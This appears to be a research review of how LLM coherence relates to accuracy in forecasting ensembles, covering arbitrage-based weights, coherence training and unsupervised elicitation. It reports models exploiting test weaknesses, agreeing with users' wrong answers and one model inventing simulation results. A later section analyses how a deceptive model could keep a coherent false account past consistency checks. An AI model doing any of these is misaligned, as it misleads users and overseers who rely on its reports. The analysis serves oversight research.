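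Newer models can do much better if they reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* had models play Twenty Questions about 40 animals and compared their probabilities with those implied by their own answers about each animal. Without reasoning, the models soon drifted far from the implied probabilities, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned. In a second game, which gave them all the probabilities they needed, reasoning models were almost exactly right. When the calculation required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of one, but it did well once it could run code. Strong reasoning models may therefore all pass simple versions of this test too.

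Messages in a discussion are harder to score than answers in a game, because it isn't obvious how likely a particular argument would be if A were false. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) handles a similar problem in games by using the opponent model's own probabilities for each move. In a discussion of a yes-or-no question, the other model's accuracy could supply the probabilities. If it is right 70 percent of the time whichever answer is true, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30, or 2.3, and should raise a 0.40 probability of "yes" to 0.61. The logarithm of that ratio is the voting weight that Ai and colleagues derive for a model with that accuracy. A second "yes" should count for less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, and for nothing if they always give the same answer.

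Small changes may be sensible when several pieces of evidence overlap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that applies Bayes' theorem to likelihoods estimated by a language model. One of its settings reduces each change in log-odds to 35 percent of its calculated size, to keep the forecasts from becoming too confident. In the poll example, that setting would give 0.49, almost the same as the model that moved to 0.50. A strict score would penalise that model for its small change.

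Another check doesn't use likelihoods. A coherent forecaster can't expect its own probability to rise, because if it did, that probability should already be higher. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies this idea to a model's successive predictions as it reads its own earlier answers. In a group discussion, a user could take all the questions on which a model started at 0.70. If its final probabilities on those questions average 0.85, it either misjudged what the other models would tell it or gave their messages too much weight. The user can run this check before any outcomes are known, but needs many questions to distinguish a steady drift from chance.

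## Does coherence still signal accuracy once models are trained for it?

Coherence is probably a weaker sign of accuracy once developers train models for it, because training can remove the conflicts between a model's answers without giving the model new information about the world. In the clearest experiment so far, such training cut the arbitrage profit available from a small model's answers, a measure of their incoherence, by more than 99 percent but left their accuracy almost unchanged. The experiment didn't test coherence weights on an ensemble, so it is an inference that such training makes the weights less useful.

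### How a weight loses its value

Coherence weighting works when a model's conflicts and its other errors have the same cause, such as not knowing the answer. Dragonevskiy found a pattern like this in Qwen2.5-7B before any coherence training. The model's median arbitrage profit on pairs of linked statements was zero for capital cities, but 0.43 to 0.48 out of a possible 0.5 when it compared the heights of two mountains or the lengths of two rivers. Dragonevskiy attributes the difference to facts the model wasn't sure of. But a smaller model from the same family scored zero on all three topics, apparently because it was almost certain of nearly everything.

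Suppose two models have ι scores of 0.10 and 0.30, and the first is more accurate. With the exponential function and β = 10, the first model gets 88 percent of the weight. If coherence training then divides both scores by 100 and changes nothing else, the first model's share drops to 50.5 percent, which is almost equal weighting. The other two functions do worse. At β = 1, the rank function still gives the first model twice the weight of the second, and the linear difference function gives the second model none, although scores of 0.001 and 0.003 may differ only through rounding.

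Coherence weighting is riskier when only some models in the ensemble have had the training. If only the less accurate of two models has had it, its score falls to 0.003 while the other's stays at 0.10. The less accurate model's share of the weight then rises from 12 to 73 percent, even though the training gave it no new information.

Other methods can have the same effect as training, such as asking for all the linked probabilities at once, using a trained corrector like Yuan and colleagues', or reconciling forecasts with one another, as FutureSearch does. A user who sees only the final probabilities can't tell whether they are coherent because the forecaster knew the subject or because the system reconciled them afterwards.

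### What the proposals would reward

Andrews proposes using arbitrage profit as a training penalty. A developer would generate sets of events with known logical relations, ask the model for probabilities, solve the linear program and penalize the profit. The penalty changes continuously with the answers, so partly correcting an incoherent set can reduce it. Andrews suggests that a second model could look for question sets that the first handles badly. The developer would also word the same problem in several ways and count a change of answer as a violation.

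Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the same linear program to reward a model for a whole set of answers, since rewards for single answers don't necessarily encourage it to think about related events. The linear program scores the set exactly, so the reward may be less noisy than one from a learned reward model. A model trained this way might learn to reason through related events even when a user asks about only one. If that worked, users would get more coherent forecasts, but asking related questions in separate sessions would no longer do much to show which models know the subject.

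Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a broader kind of training, which would maximise

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score.

In Pres and colleagues' main examples, the consistency score is 0 if a group of answers satisfies a chosen relation and −1 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much consistency matters. The relation doesn't have to involve probability. It can be, for instance, that a model shouldn't change its answer to a factual question because the user has revealed an opinion. They keep the ordinary objective because a model trained only for consistency might avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious, unhelpful answers. They also warn that consistency could hurt performance on tasks that need flexibility, though they think some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if it made models easier to audit.

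These three papers make proposals but report no training experiments, so they don't measure any effect on accuracy. However, Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced arbitrage violations, even though the training didn't reward consistency. Coherence that comes from learning to forecast can still be a sign of forecasting ability, but coherence is a less reliable sign when training rewards it directly.

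### What happened to accuracy

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on true-or-false facts, with and without a coherence penalty. The penalty was the arbitrage profit on pairs made of either a statement and its negation or the same statement in two question formats, one in Russian and one in English. In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy weakened this penalty and added an anchor, a Brier penalty on linked statements whose truth was known. The last column covers questions that require combining several comparisons.

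| Training | Runs | Profit on statement and negation | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 55% | 72–73% |
| Facts only, first experiment | 4 | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and coherence penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, weaker penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Without the anchor, two of the four runs became coherent but lost accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that this failure took two forms. The model either answered about 0.5 to everything or gave extreme answers that fitted together well but were no longer connected to the truth. With the anchor, average accuracy was about the same as after training on facts alone, and eight of the ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's stability test.

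Training on facts alone raised accuracy by about 30 points but made the model less coherent about negations. Coherence weights would therefore have favoured the untrained model over the much more accurate trained one. For a statement and its negation, ι is √2 times the arbitrage profit, so the weights follow from the average scores. At β = 10, the model trained with the coherence penalty in the first experiment would get about 100 times the weight of the one trained without it, despite being 7 points less accurate on new facts. In the second experiment, the ratio would be about 53 to 1, although the two models were nearly equal in accuracy.

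Results for other models were mixed. In Phi-3.5, a model from another family, training with the penalty and the anchor halved the profit across formats, and accuracy was 82 percent, against 78 for the control. Dragonevskiy treats such differences as within the noise. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on facts collapsed to 51 percent in one of four runs, although a small follow-up with different settings avoided the problem.

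Coherence training could also make the weights better. Dragonevskiy proves that a model can be incoherent because it imitates its training text perfectly. Suppose two people wrote equal amounts of the text, one asserting a claim and the other denying it, and the first wrote 70 percent of the formal passages and 30 percent of the informal ones. A perfect imitator gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. This gap doesn't depend on how well the model learned, so more text of the same kind wouldn't remove it. If training removed only this kind of incoherence, the incoherence that remained might be a better guide to what the model knows. Testing that would require checking whether the remaining incoherence still predicts which answers are wrong, but Dragonevskiy reports only average coherence and average accuracy.

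### Learning from consistency without labels

Consistency can sometimes bring out knowledge that a model already has. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data by a method called internal coherence maximization. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score on

α × mutual predictability − number of logical conflicts.

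The researchers measure mutual predictability by adding up the log probability the model assigns to each label when given all the other labeled examples. The score is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept. The logical rules are very simple, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right. They are meant to rule out trivial solutions, such as labeling everything "true", which would also make each label easy to predict.

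The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program labels or relabels one example, repairs any conflicts this causes, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares the results with those from training on reference labels and from an older method, contrast-consistent search. Contrast-consistent search searches the model's internals for a signal that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite values, so it is closer to the probability rule for opposites.

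| Task | Model's own labels | Reference labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human annotator) | 53.0% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that searching for consistency can recover correct answers, but mutual predictability accounts for most of that success. Wen and colleagues found that removing the logical rules often left the best results unchanged and mainly made failures more common, although on the third task the search almost always collapsed without them. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether obeying the rules of probability is a sign of knowledge.

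The method also depends on which concept is most salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems where the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only for the better poem. The method did no better than chance, because the model had not learned to associate good poems with the sun.

A more worrying failure occurs when the model consistently applies the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested contrast-consistent search and several other methods, including a less compute-intensive relative of Wen and colleagues' method in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its earlier labels. The methods were supposed to identify which political statements from a fact-checking site were true, but nearly all of them produced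 labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The logical rules can't prevent this, because "left-leaning" and "right-leaning" exclude each other just as "true" and "false" do.

Canavan and colleagues also added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

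In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B used labels from the coherence search to predict how particular groups of people would answer opinion surveys. It was right 71.7 percent of the time on one survey, compared with 71.2 percent using the groups' real answers as examples. Equally accurate but less coherent labels worked less well, so coherence itself helped. The gains were uneven, with no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia and a decline for Brazil. One model can produce a coherent set of answers for each of several countries whose opinions conflict, so coherence can't determine which country is right.

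*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both the successes and the failures. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model. Maximising coherence then means finding the set of answers with the simplest joint description under that model. This search recovers the truth if truth is the simplest pattern, but is likely to settle on political leaning if that is simpler.

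### When a false account is coherent

Contradictions often expose mistakes and lies, but a model can be wrong without contradicting itself, so people who oversee AI systems can't safely trust a model just because it contradicts itself less than others. Suppose a model answers every question with the probability that would be right if one particular false claim were true. Its answers are all coherent, so no check will find a conflict among them, however many questions it includes. This is true whether the model believes the claim or is misleading people on purpose.

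Coherence weights would then favour that model over honest but less coherent ones. In an ensemble of five, equal weighting gives the coherent but wrong model 20 percent of the total weight. Coherence weighting with β = 10 raises its share to 40 percent if the four honest models each have an ι of 0.1, and to 65 percent if they each have an ι of 0.2.

People can also be consistently wrong. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 percent accurate, while a model trained on its own labels reached 80 percent.

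Consistency training may strengthen an error that is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open-weight models one of four flaws, then trained them with seven methods that encourage agreement between samples, answer formats or prompts. These methods target agreement rather than probabilistic coherence, but the effect on stable errors is relevant to both.

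| Flaw | Share of runs in which the flaw shrank |
|---|---|
| Broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training on bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting weaknesses in tests instead of doing the task | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading cue in the text | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the flaw is. Models exploited tests in many ways, so their answers varied, but agreement with users followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. The increase in agreement with users came mostly from base models. In Llama models already trained to follow instructions, the average change was close to zero.

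A serious reply to the worry about deliberate deception is that a consistent false account is hard to keep up. An overseer can ask many questions that the model couldn't foresee, each in a separate session, so every false answer has to fit answers that the model can't see. If each new question has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing a conflict, a false account has only about an 8 percent chance of surviving 50 questions. The overseer can also choose questions whose logical links are known in advance, while the model has to work them out.

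But the reply depends heavily on how often a deceptive model contradicts itself. If the chance is 0.5 percent per question, the model gets through 50 questions without a contradiction 78 percent of the time. Honest models contradict themselves too, so coherence weights help only if deception causes more contradictions than ordinary error does. The reply also doesn't apply to a model that is sincerely wrong, because it can answer from what it believes without keeping track of a second account.

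Published work on consistency training does little to settle this question. Africa and Mani didn't test deceptive models, and they expect deception to be one of the coherent flaws. Canavan and colleagues also exclude models that might deliberately interfere with the methods. Pres and colleagues describe a check that goes beyond comparing answers. If a model's reasoning names a fact as decisive, the overseer changes that fact and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. A misleading explanation could fail this check even if all the model's probabilities were coherent.

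### Signs that the weight has gone stale

The easiest sign to spot that coherence may no longer signal accuracy is scores that bunch near zero. A user can score the models again on a second set of questions, and if their order changes, the differences are probably noise. A user can also check how confident the answers are. Dragonevskiy uses a measure that is 0 for an answer of 0.5, about 0.53 for an answer of 0.9, and 1 for complete certainty. SmolLM3-3B scored much higher on real subjects than on invented ones, as expected if a model has knowledge of the subject. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere.

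Another sign is that coherence improves from one version of a model to the next while accuracy doesn't. The fair comparison is between the two versions' Brier scores after correction. If the new version's corrected forecasts are no better, it doesn't merit a larger weight. For forecasts whose outcomes are years away, the user would have to run this check on similar questions that resolve sooner.

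Coherence scores can also depend on how the user groups or words the questions. A large gap between the scores for joint and separate answers is a warning sign, as is a gap between question formats. Qwen2.5-7B's median arbitrage profit within a single format was 0.0001, but betting on the same statement across two formats earned 0.064 on average and more than 0.25 on 13 percent of statements.

Questions that test new rules can make the scores informative again, but perhaps not for long. Dragonevskiy's penalty covered only pairs of statements, but in all ten runs of the second experiment the models also became more coherent on an untrained rule about chains of comparisons. If low scores on new rules also stop predicting smaller errors, the user should set β to 0 and average the corrected answers equally, or weight the models by their track records.
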